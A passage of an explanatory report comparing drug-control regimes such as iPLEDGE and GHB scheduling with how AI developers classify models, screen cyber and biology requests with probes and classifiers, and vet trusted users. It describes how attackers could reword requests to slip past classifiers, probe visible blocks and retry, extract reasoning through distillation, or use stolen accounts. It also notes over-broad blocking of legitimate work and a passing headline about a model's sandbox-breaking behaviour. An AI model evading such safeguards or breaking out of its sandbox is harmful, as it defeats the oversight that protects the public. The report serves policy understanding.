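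The word "unduly" leaves a lot to the FDA's judgment, but the law requires the agency to revisit the question. The manufacturer must assess the programme within 18 months, within three years and in the seventh year, although the FDA can waive later assessments once the risks are under control. Each assessment must cover whether the programme is meeting its goals or needs to change. The FDA must also consult patients, doctors and pharmacists about the burden.

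### iPLEDGE, from the doctor's office to the pharmacy

Isotretinoin's programme, iPLEDGE, is one of the most demanding. The drug treats severe acne that other treatments have not cleared, and taking any amount of it during pregnancy carries an extremely high risk of birth defects. According to the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, the programme began in 2005, became a REMS in 2010, and covers every manufacturer's version of the drug.

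Doctors must enroll before they can prescribe isotretinoin, and they must renew every year. The iPLEDGE REMS's *Prescriber Guide* (2026) then has them sort patients into those who can get pregnant and those who cannot. The first group includes patients who have had their tubes tied, whose partners have had vasectomies, or who are abstinent. For a patient in that group, a first prescription involves these steps:

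1. The patient has a negative pregnancy test in a medical setting, receives counseling, signs consent forms and joins the programme.
2. For at least a month, the patient uses two approved forms of contraception together or commits to abstinence.
3. At least 30 days after the first test, the patient has a second one in a medical setting. If the patient's periods are regular, this test must fall within the first five days of a period.
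4. The doctor enters the result and the patient's contraceptive methods on the iPLEDGE website and confirms the counseling.
5. The patient logs in separately, answers questions about the risks and enters the same information about contraception.
6. The pharmacist asks the system for an authorization number. If every requirement is complete, the system issues the number and a date after which the pharmacist must not hand over the drug.

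The patient has seven days to collect the capsules, counting the day of the test as the first. A patient who misses the deadline has to take another test. The pharmacist can dispense at most 30 days' supply and no refills, so the patient repeats a shorter version of the process every month, with a new test and new questions. The patient takes two more tests, one at the last dose and one 30 days later.

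The iPLEDGE REMS system does most of the checking before the pharmacist makes the final check. According to the program's *Pharmacist Guide* (2023), the system confirms that the doctor and the patient reported the same main form of contraception. The program also requires pharmacies to buy the drug only from registered wholesalers and forbids them to sell or lend it to each other.

Patients who cannot get pregnant need only enrollment, counseling and a new prescription each month. The restrictions depend on the patient as well as the drug, and the strictest ones apply only to patients who could face the main danger.

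The rule against undue burdens has had some effect here. In November 2023 the FDA told manufacturers to loosen several requirements, and it approved the changes in February 2026. Doctors may now let patients use home pregnancy tests once treatment has begun, and patients who miss their first seven-day window no longer have to wait before trying again. The FDA had already tolerated home tests for some time. It knew that patients could falsify the results, because one institution had found that 15.7% of 89 patients using home tests during the COVID-19 pandemic did so, in some cases by sending a picture from the internet. The FDA accepted that risk for the monthly tests but still requires the two pre-treatment tests to be done in a medical setting.

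### One substance in several classes

A drug's schedule often depends on the product that contains it. Codeine, an opioid used for pain and coughs, can fall into three schedules. By itself, it belongs in Schedule II as an opium derivative. A tablet with up to 90 milligrams of codeine and a therapeutic amount of a non-narcotic medicine goes in Schedule III. A mixture with no more than 200 milligrams of codeine per 100 milliliters goes in Schedule V if its other active ingredients add medical value of their own.

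These limits make large doses of codeine harder to take. Someone would have to drink 45 milliliters of the strongest Schedule V mixture to get as much codeine as one 90-milligram tablet contains, and would swallow the other ingredients too. Manufacturers add atropine to diphenoxylate, a diarrhea treatment chemically related to opioids, specifically to discourage large doses, because too much atropine makes people feel ill. Diphenoxylate alone is in Schedule II, but a dose of up to 2.5 milligrams is in Schedule V if it also contains at least 25 micrograms of atropine. This kind of protection is part of the product, but it can hurt people who take large doses anyway. For example, many codeine tablets contain acetaminophen, which damages the liver in large doses.

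Gamma-hydroxybutyric acid (GHB) is a harder case because the medicine contains the same active substance as the street drug, with nothing added to discourage abuse. GHB is a sedative that people took at nightclubs and that criminals used in sexual assaults. By March 2000 the DEA had documented more than 5,700 overdoses and encounters with the police, and 65 deaths. Meanwhile, researchers were testing GHB as a treatment for cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle control that affected about 65% of the estimated 180,000 Americans with narcolepsy.

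Congress ordered the DEA to put GHB in Schedule I and any GHB medicine that the FDA later approved in Schedule III. Congress was following a 1999 letter in which HHS had argued for separate treatment of GHB in authorized studies. None of the abuse reports that supported Schedule I involved GHB from such a study. HHS did not expect people to start getting the drug from studies, because they could easily make it from openly sold materials. HHS thought that GHB's potential for abuse and dependence under a study's controls was typical of Schedule IV. However, the study drug did not yet have the accepted medical use that Schedule IV requires. It met only Schedule II's weaker standard of accepted use "with severe restrictions," so HHS recommended Schedule III, which lies between the two.

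The pharmacology was the same, so the split was justified by where the abused drug came from. That is a sensible criterion, but the evidence didn't fully support the conclusion. The lack of diversion from small, closely supervised studies doesn't show that a medicine on general sale wouldn't be diverted.

The FDA's later controls partly preserve the conditions of those studies. The medicine, sodium oxybate, is a salt of GHB. When the FDA approved a new version called Lumryz in 2023, it required a REMS because of the risk of "inappropriate prescribing, misuse, abuse, and diversion." Doctors must be certified and must screen patients for a history of alcohol or drug abuse, among other things. Ordinary pharmacies do not stock an older version, Xyrem, or its generic equivalent. According to the FDA's *Xyrem (sodium oxybate) Information*, certified pharmacies check each prescription against both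 programmes' records and then ship the drug directly to the patient.

The DEA added further duties for approved GHB medicines in its *Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements for Drug Products Containing Gamma-Hydroxybutyric Acid (GHB)* (2005). Congress had kept Schedule I criminal penalties for misuse of these medicines. A patient with narcolepsy can therefore get refills under Schedule III rules, but someone who sells the same bottle illegally faces Schedule I penalties. Anthropic likewise sells one underlying model in two configurations with different restrictions.

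### How the criteria compare with those for AI

The most obvious difference between classifying drugs and classifying AI models is that a drug's usefulness can change its class. Once a Schedule I drug is proven to work as a medicine, the main obstacle to moving it to Schedule II is gone, even if it is just as easy to abuse as before. The thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use for weapons and cyberattacks describe only what a model could help someone do, or how much harm might follow, so a model that was invaluable to vaccine researchers would be in the same class as an equally dangerous one that was useless to them. Developers consider benefits mostly afterwards, when they decide how strict the safeguards should be, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards.

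There are two reasons for leaving benefit out. The FDA can ask whether a drug helps a particular group of patients with a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to add up their benefits. And if a model could help someone start a pandemic, its everyday usefulness probably wouldn't justify selling it without strong safeguards. The second reason is much weaker for lower thresholds, such as Google's tracked level, which concerns significant but not severe harm. At that level, a developer could reasonably weigh benefit more as the FDA does, by asking how much a restriction would hinder virologists or security teams and whether the reduction in risk justifies it.

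Drug regulators and AI developers also use different evidence. When Congress acted on GHB, the DEA could count overdoses and deaths, and HHS could check whether any of the abused drug had come from a study. The FDA still receives reports of pregnancies among isotretinoin patients. AI developers mostly classify a model before release, using written questions and simulated tasks as proxies for the harm they fear.

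The contrast is smaller for a new medicine, which has no history of abuse on the street. If a new drug affects the central nervous system and seems open to abuse, the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), passes that information to the DEA. Once HHS has recommended a schedule from II to V and the FDA has approved the drug, the DEA has 90 days to issue a rule. At that point, there is little evidence on several of the eight factors beyond trials and comparisons with similar drugs. But the trials involve people taking the drug, and evidence from ordinary use follows.

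Drugs usually harm patients one at a time, so regulators can learn from early cases. AI developers can't wait to learn from early biological attacks. Cyberattacks are perhaps more like drug harms, because they are common enough that developers might learn from real misuse which models contribute to them, rather than relying only on tests like the Firefox exercise.

Drug law is no more precise than the AI frameworks, since it also puts no number on "high potential for abuse." The DEA and HHS partly make up for this by comparing each drug with many others they have already classified. Drug law sets precise limits only for particular products, such as 90 milligrams of codeine in a tablet, and nobody has a comparable unit for the dangerous knowledge in an AI model's answer.

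A drug manufacturer supplies much of the evidence about its product, but HHS evaluates the science and the DEA assigns the schedule, whereas each AI company classifies its own models. Drug law also puts a time limit on some precautionary decisions. Emergency scheduling expires unless the DEA completes the normal process, so the agency must gather better evidence or let the restrictions lapse. AI developers face no comparable deadline for confirming a class they assigned out of caution.

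## What changes from one model to the next

Anthropic's CB-1 class covers models that could significantly help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. The class has no standard set of restrictions, unlike Schedule II, where every drug comes with the same prescription rules. By November 2026 Anthropic had put its whole current lineup in CB-1, from the cheapest model to the most capable, but the models still differed in what they would help with and who could use them. For example, Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*), while Haiku 5.5 blocks only requests for help with weapons.

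| Model | Class | What the biology classifiers block | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | CB-1 | Help with chemical and biological weapons | Anyone |
| Sonnet 5.5 | CB-1 | Help with chemical and biological weapons | Anyone |
| Opus 5.5 | CB-1 | The same, plus research biology that could serve good or harmful ends | Anyone |
| Fable 5.2 | CB-1 | The same, plus most biology research | Anyone |
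| Mythos 5.2 | CB-1 | Less than Fable 5.2, for vetted life scientists | Vetted organisations, and business customers through a code-scanning product |

Anthropic's reports on the 5.5 models explain why Opus has tighter biology restrictions than Sonnet. Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to known weapons, so the two share a class. But Anthropic estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5 in the abilities needed to develop new weapons, and noted that it struggled with long, open-ended research. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 on such research, and Anthropic gave it the same broad biology safeguards as Fable 5.1. None of these models crossed the CB-2 threshold for new weapons. In effect, Anthropic considers how close a model is to the next class when deciding how much biology to block within its current one.

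CB-1 is therefore more like a REMS, where the FDA chooses the restrictions drug by drug, than a drug schedule. The evidence behind each choice also varies. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, without the expert exercises it used for its strongest models.

The results of refusal training differ much less across the lineup. Anthropic gave its models 61 cyber-related coding requests that break its usage policy, such as requests to write malware, with the extra safeguards turned off. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the time, Haiku 5.5 84.3%, Sonnet 5.5 85.2% and Mythos 5.1 88.5%. Failures to refuse matter more when a model can give better help, which is why Anthropic relies more on separate classifiers for its stronger models.

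### One model, sold as Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable kind of model, to a small group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software under Project Glasswing, because the company did not yet have safeguards it trusted for general release. In June it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

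Anthropic has kept this pairing, with one set of weights, through version 5.2. It lifts safeguards one field at a time, so the name Mythos covers more than one configuration. At the June launch, Anthropic removed the cyber safeguards for Glasswing partners. It also planned a version for selected biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. A security team that has passed Anthropic's checks therefore does not automatically get help with virology.

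Some customers can use Mythos without passing those checks. Pogorelec notes that any Claude Enterprise customer can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, watches for new ones as the code changes and tracks fixes. Here Anthropic limits the task instead of the user, giving customers the stronger model's skill at finding bugs within a tool built for defence.

The safeguards on Fable can also affect ordinary work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two models have the same weights, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap. Anthropic acknowledges that they likely lowered Fable's benchmark scores.

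Sharing weights also has a safety drawback. In May 2025, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differed in ability as well as in safeguards, so someone who got past Sonnet 4's refusals still had only Sonnet 4's abilities. Because Fable and Mythos share weights, getting past Fable's classifiers gives someone the abilities of Mythos. This design therefore depends much more on classifiers than the 2025 split did.

### What happens to a cyber request

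Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes two stages of screening for cybersecurity:

1. While Fable processes a request, a probe examines the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The probe screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
2. A second classifier, itself a language model trained for this purpose, examines the conversations that the probe has flagged. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block.
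3. If the conversation passes, Fable answers. If it doesn't, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces, and the user sees a notice.

The first stage has to use little compute because it runs on every conversation, including requests for recipes. A probe adds little work because it reads activations the model already computes. The second stage uses more compute per conversation but runs on far fewer of them.

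To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks from automated systems that try to break the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

Fallback largely determines how much cyber help the public gets from Fable. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gave no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. That conclusion holds only for requests the classifiers catch, and a determined attacker would try to write requests they miss.

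The model that answers blocked requests varies by field and over time. In June 2026, cyber and biology requests fell back to Opus 4.8. By September, biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5 while cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic kept that arrangement for Fable 5.2. This is probably because a fallback model has to be weak enough in the relevant field. Opus 5 wrote working exploits in more than half its trials on the Firefox test. Opus 5.5 is even stronger. With its safeguards off, it rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 published software flaws, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5 also carries the broad biology research restrictions that Opus 5 does not, so it would be a poor choice for answering the biology questions that Fable cannot.

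For someone with a legitimate question, an answer from an older model is usually better than a refusal, but falling back to one doesn't always get the task done. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened.

### Four categories of cyber use

Fable 5 was suspended after a government directive in June. Anthropic then published a detailed account of what its cyber classifiers should block, which sorts requests into four categories.

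| Category | Examples | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Should block all | Should block all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by attacking them, writing exploits, breaking out of a virtual machine | Should block | Should block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allows many, but blocks a large fraction | Allows searches for flaws in source code |
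| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Should allow, but blocks some | Should allow, and blocks less than Fable 5 |

Anthropic prohibits uses that help attackers far more than they help defenders. The distinction isn't always clear. Defenders regularly practise evading security software, for instance, but Anthropic prohibits help with it because it can do so much harm and is so common in real attacks.

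High-risk uses are part of many security professionals' daily work. The same exploit can be legitimate or criminal depending on whether the system's owner hired someone to write it, and a classifier can't reliably determine that from the conversation alone. Anthropic therefore blocks high-risk requests from the general public but can allow them for customers it has vetted. Prohibited uses stay blocked at every level of access.

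Finding flaws is the hardest activity to classify as allowed or blocked, because a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it. Anthropic tried to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find, while letting it find easier ones. This follows the idea of uplift closely, but it must be awkward to enforce, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, and the threshold changes whenever another company releases a stronger model.

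Fable 5.1 has a simpler rule. It allows searches for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program that its developers work with. It blocks them in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form that outsiders usually get. Anthropic reasons that attackers more often have to work from binaries. A classifier can probably tell source code from binaries more easily than it can judge the difficulty of an undiscovered flaw. The rule will still frustrate some defenders, such as a hospital that wants to check a device whose manufacturer won't share the source code.

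Weaker models have somewhat looser restrictions. Opus 5 has the same rule about source code as Fable 5.1 but blocks defensive coding less often. Sonnet 5 also blocks it less often, and its classifiers missed some of the searches in binaries that Anthropic counts as violations.

### The safety margin

Fable 5.1 blocks more harmless work than Opus 5 because its safety margin is wider, even though both models follow the same rule on source code. Anthropic creates the margin by setting a classifier's cutoff to catch some requests that it would prefer to allow. With a wide margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifier misses fewer dangerous requests but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any of its earlier models.

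A wide margin makes sense for a capable model because a harmful request that the classifier misses can do more damage. The right width also depends on how accurate the classifier is and how long the developer is willing to spend improving it before release. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards."

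The result was most visible in biology. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer certain this was enough. Its models were getting better at practical science, and it was concerned that well-resourced groups might use them for dangerous research.

In one test, Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, even without explicit training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. For the time being, Anthropic had Fable 5 hand most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, whatever their purpose.

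Anthropic's loosening of these safeguards in August mainly helped people with everyday questions about health and biology, such as what a laboratory result means, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Research questions still went to an Opus model. The classifiers had become better at telling a patient from a virologist, but Anthropic had not found the model to be less dangerous and still treated it as CB-1. Part of the earlier restriction had therefore been there because the classifiers were imprecise.

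Differences in classifier quality complicate setting safeguards by measured capability. Two equally dangerous models could reasonably have different restrictions if one developer had better classifiers. A customer whose request is blocked also can't tell how much of the block is due to the model's ability and how much to the classifier's errors.

### Keeping customers' data

Anthropic introduced its 30-day data retention rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applies even to business customers who use the models through another company's platform, and it covers future models of similar or greater ability. It helps with attacks spread across many requests, which the classifiers may miss because each request looks harmless. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data and to log each time a person looked at it.

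Unlike the classifier rules, this restriction applies to Mythos as well as Fable. A vetted customer gets more help with risky work but is still monitored. This seems sensible, since a stolen Mythos account would be more useful to an attacker than a stolen Fable one.

The rule was a problem for businesses that handle confidential information. In September, after feedback from customers, Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers store the records in cloud systems they control, and by default their own staff do any human review. Anthropic developed this with more than 100 customers in fields such as banking, healthcare and law, and planned to introduce it in stages from the autumn.

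Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. For those customers, it at least temporarily gave up a protection it had made compulsory three months before. An established bank is probably much less likely to be an attacker than an anonymous account, but criminals can break into a bank's account, and then nobody would have the records.

### A safeguard that users could not see

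Fable 5 also launched with two classifiers for dangers other than weapons and cyberattacks. One looks for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers on a large scale and uses them to train a competing model. Anthropic worries that the copy would have much of Fable's ability without its safeguards. In September, Anthropic also stopped new accounts on its programming interface from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, a technique distillers had used to extract that reasoning.

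The other classifier screens for frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards." Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that a classifier would also hold back the people most willing to ignore those terms.

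No capability threshold triggered this safeguard. Anthropic judged the model to be well below its own engineers at AI research and was unsure how serious the risk was. The safeguard also happens to protect Anthropic from its competitors. The company's safety argument may be sincere, but outsiders have good reason to want to know when a restriction like this is operating.

Users could not find out when the first version of this classifier had intervened, although Fable 5 notified them when its other classifiers had. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the criticism that followed, including from the policy writer Dean W. Ball, and Anthropic's reversal. By June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic had revised the system card to describe a safeguard that, like the others, falls back to an Opus model.

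Hiding a safeguard has some advantage, because every visible block gives an attacker information. When Anthropic tests its cyber classifiers with an automated attacker, the attacker can detect each block, then go back and try something else. A real attacker could do the same.

Secrecy is worse for everyone else, because honest users who get a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the developer has intervened. Researchers who measure the model's abilities could unknowingly publish misleading results. Users also can't report false positives they don't notice, so the developer loses one of its best ways to learn that a classifier is too broad. By contrast, even under iPLEDGE's strict requirements, pharmacists know when the system has withheld an authorization number.

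### One class for a whole family

In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in both biology and cybersecurity, so it could not release any of them with only basic protections. It adapted the safeguards to each model.

This is close to what Anthropic does within CB-1. Both companies use the class as a minimum and make further distinctions model by model. A shared class prevents a user who is blocked on the strongest model from switching to a cheaper one in the same family that lacks comparable safeguards. It also means the developer doesn't have to prove that a smaller model falls just short of a threshold. The drawback is that the label gives very little information about how the models differ. A customer choosing between Sol and Luna would need to know what each one blocks, and can't learn that from the "High" label.

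GPT-6 Astra, with its Critical label in cybersecurity, is a full class above the GPT-5.6 family.

### When the safeguards are not ready

A developer whose model is too capable for its safeguards can limit access to people it trusts, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It can release the model with a wide safety margin and accept many false positives, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. It can also delay release. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

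A wide margin mainly burdens people who work in biology or security. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, so most customers got the full model. A pause, by contrast, withholds the next model from every customer, including people such as accountants who would never have triggered a classifier.

Accepting that drawback is easiest to justify when the developer doubts that its filters will catch dangerous requests even with a wide margin. Blocking more harmless questions does little against a jailbreak that makes a dangerous question look harmless. Because Fable and Mythos share weights, a failed filter exposes everything the model can do.

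The pause covers new models, so Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, remained on sale. A pause on general release also allows Anthropic to give a new model to a few vetted partners, as in April. If Anthropic does that while its models improve faster than its filters, the gap between what those partners and the public can use will widen.

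## How vetted users get fewer restrictions

The text of a cyber request often doesn't show whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, so developers check some customers in advance and loosen the safeguards for those who pass. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) presents strict defaults and exemptions as parts of one policy. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model. If so, a model's measured capability is not enough to determine how much to restrict it.

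### From Project Glasswing to open applications

At first, Anthropic chose the users itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners for Mythos Preview in April. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

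In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had joined too.

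Meanwhile, Anthropic ran an early version of the Cyber Verification Program. Anyone doing legitimate security work could apply, but the programme had only one level and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, far too many to select by hand. Anthropic merged the two programmes on October 6, 2026.

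Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Each flaw remains dangerous until someone patches it. Two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### The three levels

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels. All of them include Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but they differ in which activities the safeguards allow.

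| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
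| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence that the applicant does red-team testing. An established testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. An in-house team names its leader, documents its employer's security programme and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

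Members must also meet security requirements, because a thief could use an approved customer's account. Defense members must use multi-factor authentication and, at least every seven days, replace their API keys, which work like passwords for software that calls a model. From December 15, 2026, they will need a phishing-resistant login method, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys. Red Team organisations must also run background checks, control the devices their testers use and restrict outgoing network connections. Specialized Access adds requirements for single sign-on and malware protection.

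Organisations attest to these controls themselves, but Anthropic's software enforces some of them. For example, if a developer console customer exceeds the user limit, all its workspaces lose the exemption until it is back within the limit.

Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes this as accepting more surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. But organisations that Anthropic has already exempted from data retention on Fable or Mythos can also use the programme without retention for internal work. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion."

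The exemption covers only cybersecurity and, by default, only an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients, and Anthropic approves only services and products whose customers never direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because they can try to steer the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a finished patch has little opportunity to do that.

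Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Operating a power grid is not enough by itself. For current models, Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new review. It is unclear from the word "collaboration" whether a government agency can veto an applicant.

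### The programme for life scientists

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs biologists to apply separately through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which can give them access to the model's advanced capabilities in their field.

Vetting biologists is probably harder in some ways than vetting security testers. The owner of a computer system can authorise an attack on it, and a tester can show that permission to Anthropic. Nobody can authorise work on a pathogen in quite the same way, although a university or biosafety committee can vouch for a person and a project. A leak could also do more lasting damage. A software company can patch the flaw behind a leaked exploit, but there is no equivalent fix for leaked knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous.

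### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI introduced its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, and included individuals from the start. In April it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves," and promised clear, objective criteria instead. It also gave a limited group access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse less security work. Government AI testing bodies in the United States and Britain received access to evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards.

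Anthropic loosens restrictions on Mythos by removing classifiers, whereas OpenAI gives the model further training. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explained that the Cyber version differed from ordinary GPT-5.5 mainly in helping with more tasks, and was not meant to be much more capable.

OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels, Blue and Red, in August. OpenAI makes the exemption depend on both the user and the model, as these examples show:

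| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI loosens the safeguards on its strongest models only for the organisations it has vetted most closely. Anthropic gives even an individual Defense member access to Mythos 5.2 and relies on classifiers to keep that person within defensive work. OpenAI's approach relies less on classifiers to distinguish defence from attack, but a Blue member must do some legitimate work with an older model. OpenAI says part of this restriction is temporary because it is working on extending the Blue exemption to the original GPT-6 Astra.

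GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, has the tightest conditions. OpenAI, in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes it as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first because of concerns about misuse.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI checks a government ID through the identity company Persona and considers other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, and members can lose their approval if their account no longer has a qualifying key. On the newer models, approved users must turn on Daybreak before a request faces fewer restrictions. This reduces the risk from someone who briefly takes over an account, but only if that person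 doesn't find the setting.

### How this compares with ETASU

The strictest measures the FDA can attach to a drug, called elements to assure safe use (ETASU), also make access depend on vetting. Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI do has a counterpart in iPLEDGE, the programme for the acne drug isotretinoin.

| | iPLEDGE | AI access programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Doctors enroll and renew every year, and patients join after counselling | Users or their employers prove who they are and describe their work |
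| Conditions of use | Pregnancy tests and contraception for patients who can get pregnant | Secure logins, and authority to test the systems involved |
| Monitoring | New tests and questions every month | Automated checks on use, and stored records in most cases |
| Loss of access | The system withholds authorization when a requirement is missing | The developer can block a request or withdraw the exemption |

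iPLEDGE checks the doctor's answers against the patient's, whereas an applicant to an AI programme supplies most of the evidence about itself, sometimes backed by a public register or an accreditation body. Once treatment starts, however, the pharmacist cannot see what a patient does at home. AI developers can examine each request as it arrives, so they can partly make up for weaker checks at the start, at least where they keep the data.

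The legal differences are larger. Drug manufacturers run REMS programmes under FDA supervision, and the law forbids those programmes from unduly burdening patients' access. Anthropic and OpenAI write their own rules, judge applications under them and can change them when they like. No similar law requires them to limit the burden on a security team or a laboratory.

Rejected applicants also have little recourse. In July, Anthropic acknowledged in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered an appeal form. By December, it was telling rejected applicants that they could reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Reapplying may be quicker than appealing, but it does little to help applicants whose original evidence was already sufficient.

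OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. In one case, OpenAI corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised for the error, but those users had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

### When restricted access leaks

Regulators call it diversion when drugs leave the legal supply and reach people who have no right to them. AI access can also reach unauthorized people, as happened with Mythos in 2026. Careful vetting can't prevent this by itself, because it establishes who holds an account but not who uses it.

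Several people can share a stolen login without using it up, unlike a diverted bottle of pills. But a developer can close the account within minutes of discovering the problem, while nobody can recall a pill that someone has swallowed. The developer can also use any stored records to see what the intruder did.

Many of the security duties make more sense as protection against diversion than as tests of a member's honesty. If a key expires after seven days, a thief has at most a week to use it. User limits and background checks reduce the number of people who could pass on their access. The ban on unapproved services for clients resembles iPLEDGE's rule that pharmacies may not sell or lend isotretinoin to each other. Both rules forbid an organisation that passed the checks from supplying others that didn't.

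### Who waits longer or is left out

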